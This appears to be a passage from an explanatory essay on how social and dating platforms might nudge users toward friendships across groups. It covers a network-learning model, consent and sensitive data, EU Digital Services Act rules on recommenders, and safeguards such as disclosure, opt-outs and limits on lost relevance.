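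In one model, people decide whether to take a risk, such as going to university, without knowing whether they will benefit, so they look at what happened to their friends in the previous cohort. Some people can go at no cost and always do, so others learn nothing from their success. People learn instead from friends who went even though they had to bear a cost.

Suppose that university is worth the cost. Green people who would have to pay go only if they have seen it work for someone else who paid, while blue people who would have to pay go by default. Then

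chance that a green person's friend is a useful example: q = h × a × g + (1 − h) × b

share of paying green people who go in the next cohort = 1 − (1 − q)^d

Here h is the share of a green person's friends who are green, d is the number of friends, and a and b are the shares of green and blue people who would have to pay. Among green people in the last cohort who would have to pay, g is the share who went. Aybas and Jackson illustrate the model with a = 60% and b = 30%. The table shows the long-run value of g.

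| Friends each green person observes | Half of them green | 90% of them green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 7% |
| 2 | 52% | 54% |
| 3 | 76% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% |

With one friend each, green people do better in a mixed network. A blue friend is a useful example 30% of the time, while a green friend is one only if they had to pay and also went, which few do. With more friends, more green people see someone succeed and go themselves. Once over half of those who must pay are going, a green friend is useful more than 30% of the time, and homophily starts to help. The general condition is

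homophily helps green people if a > b and d > ln(1 − b/a) / ln(1 − b)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 1.9 friends. If green people were no more likely than blue people to face the cost, homophily would put green people at a disadvantage no matter how many friends they had.

The threshold of two friends counts only friends whose costs, decisions and results a person can observe, and most Facebook contacts would not qualify. The result also depends on how people get information. Aybas and Jackson contrast their model with one by Ilan Lobel and Evan Sadler, in which people receive information regardless of what their friends decide. In that model, homophily is more useful in sparse networks than in dense ones.

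Aybas and Jackson conclude that it can be best to encourage cross-group ties early and same-group ties later. Suppose each green person has three friends, and no green person who must pay for university has ever gone. In the fourth cohort, the share of green people who must pay and still go is 55% if 90% of their friends are green throughout, 74% if half are green throughout, and 81% if half are green for the first two cohorts and 90% are green after that.

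A temporary nudge could therefore succeed even though its effect on integration fades, provided it spreads knowledge that a group can pass on among its own members once it has enough examples. But people need new job leads each time they look for work, so cross-group ties remain useful as long as one group hears about more vacancies.

### Sensitive data and consent

To steer by group, a platform has to know or guess each user's group. Guessing from profile pictures, as research assistants did at Rice, would mean classifying users without asking them. Asking can offend people too. *A conditional embrace*, an interview study of ethnic-minority users of Swedish gay dating sites, quotes one who blamed racist behaviour partly on the boxes where users state their ethnicity and the ethnicities they like. An app could keep such answers off profiles and use them only to check for bias, but users would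 have to trust it to do so.

A platform can use some nudges, such as relaxing the requirement for mutual contacts, without knowing which groups its users belong to. It would need group data only to check whether the change had worked, and a survey of volunteers might provide enough.

Users often do not know that a platform is steering them. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, notes that recommenders usually disguise exploratory items as ordinary recommendations. LinkedIn's privacy policy said it could use members' data for research, but critics still objected to its experiment with weak ties. In Popular Science's *LinkedIn's recent social research reveals what helps get people jobs*, the information ethicist Michael Zimmer points out that some users may have had better access to jobs than others. LinkedIn could reply that nobody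 knew beforehand which version was better. A company that steers to help one group has less of an excuse, because it intends the difference.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *Recommender systems*. Its main rules on recommenders concern information and choice:

- Under Article 27, online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* adds that users must be able to reach these options easily. Freshfields, a law firm, says that platforms need not list every parameter or reveal its exact weight.
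- Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone.
- Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that arise from the design of their recommenders, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains.

The act is stricter about advertising. Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* reports that Article 26 bans ads targeted by profiling that uses sensitive data. The ban does not cover friend suggestions, but the EU's general privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

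None of these articles specifies how far a platform's suggestions should mix groups. A company could probably comply with Article 27 by listing "variety" among its main parameters, and few users would realize from this that the company was trying to change whom they befriend. American law requires even less of dating apps. Hutson complains in Lefkowitz's article that a small bar in North Dakota has more civil rights obligations than a platform with nine million daily visitors. But the bar's obligations cover how it treats its customers and don't extend to whom those customers talk to.

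### What should a platform have to do first?

A platform should at least tell users that it steers their suggestions. The notice should appear beside the suggestions, where people will read it. It should explain the policy in general rather than label individual people, since a label such as "shown for diversity" would embarrass the people the policy is meant to help.

An opt-out gives users more control. The most selective users would probably opt out first, but they would have accepted few of the suggestions anyway, so the nudge might lose little of its effect. Users also need a way to opt out of being recommended, because someone who is happy to see a wider range of profiles may not want a wider range of strangers to see their own.

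A platform could also limit how much relevance it gives up. Suppose blue users accept 18% of blue suggestions and 12% of green ones. Changing a list from nine blue and one green suggestion to seven blue and three green lowers the expected number of new ties from 1.74 to 1.62, a loss of 7%. If users accept only 6% of green suggestions, the loss is 14%. A 10% limit would allow the change in the first case but not in the second, where the platform could show only two green people. The limit protects users from large losses of relevance, but it restricts steering most where users are least willing to accept people from the other group. And if the platform measures relevance by clicks, the limit has the problems that Ekstrand and Willemsen describe.

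A policy could meet all three standards even if the smaller group didn't want it, although it would require more effort from each of that group's members. In the example population, 210 additional cross-group ties would mean three for each blue person and seven for each green person. Ekstrand and Willemsen recommend involving users in the design of recommenders. For a nudge between groups, the platform should consult the smaller group separately, because the larger one would dominate a survey of all users. Members of the smaller group will still disagree with one another, and a majority of them cannot consent for the rest, so each person would still need the opt-out.

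The safeguards a platform needs depend on what it changes. If a professional network adds two people from another group to a list of ten, users can easily ignore them, so disclosure with an opt-out seems enough. The same goes for a dating app that stops assuming a same-race preference in users who have stated none. Removing a filter that people use is a bigger step. In the simulation, it left many of those people without a partner. An app should remove such a filter only if a trial shows that the change benefits the minority users it is meant to help, and if those users support it.
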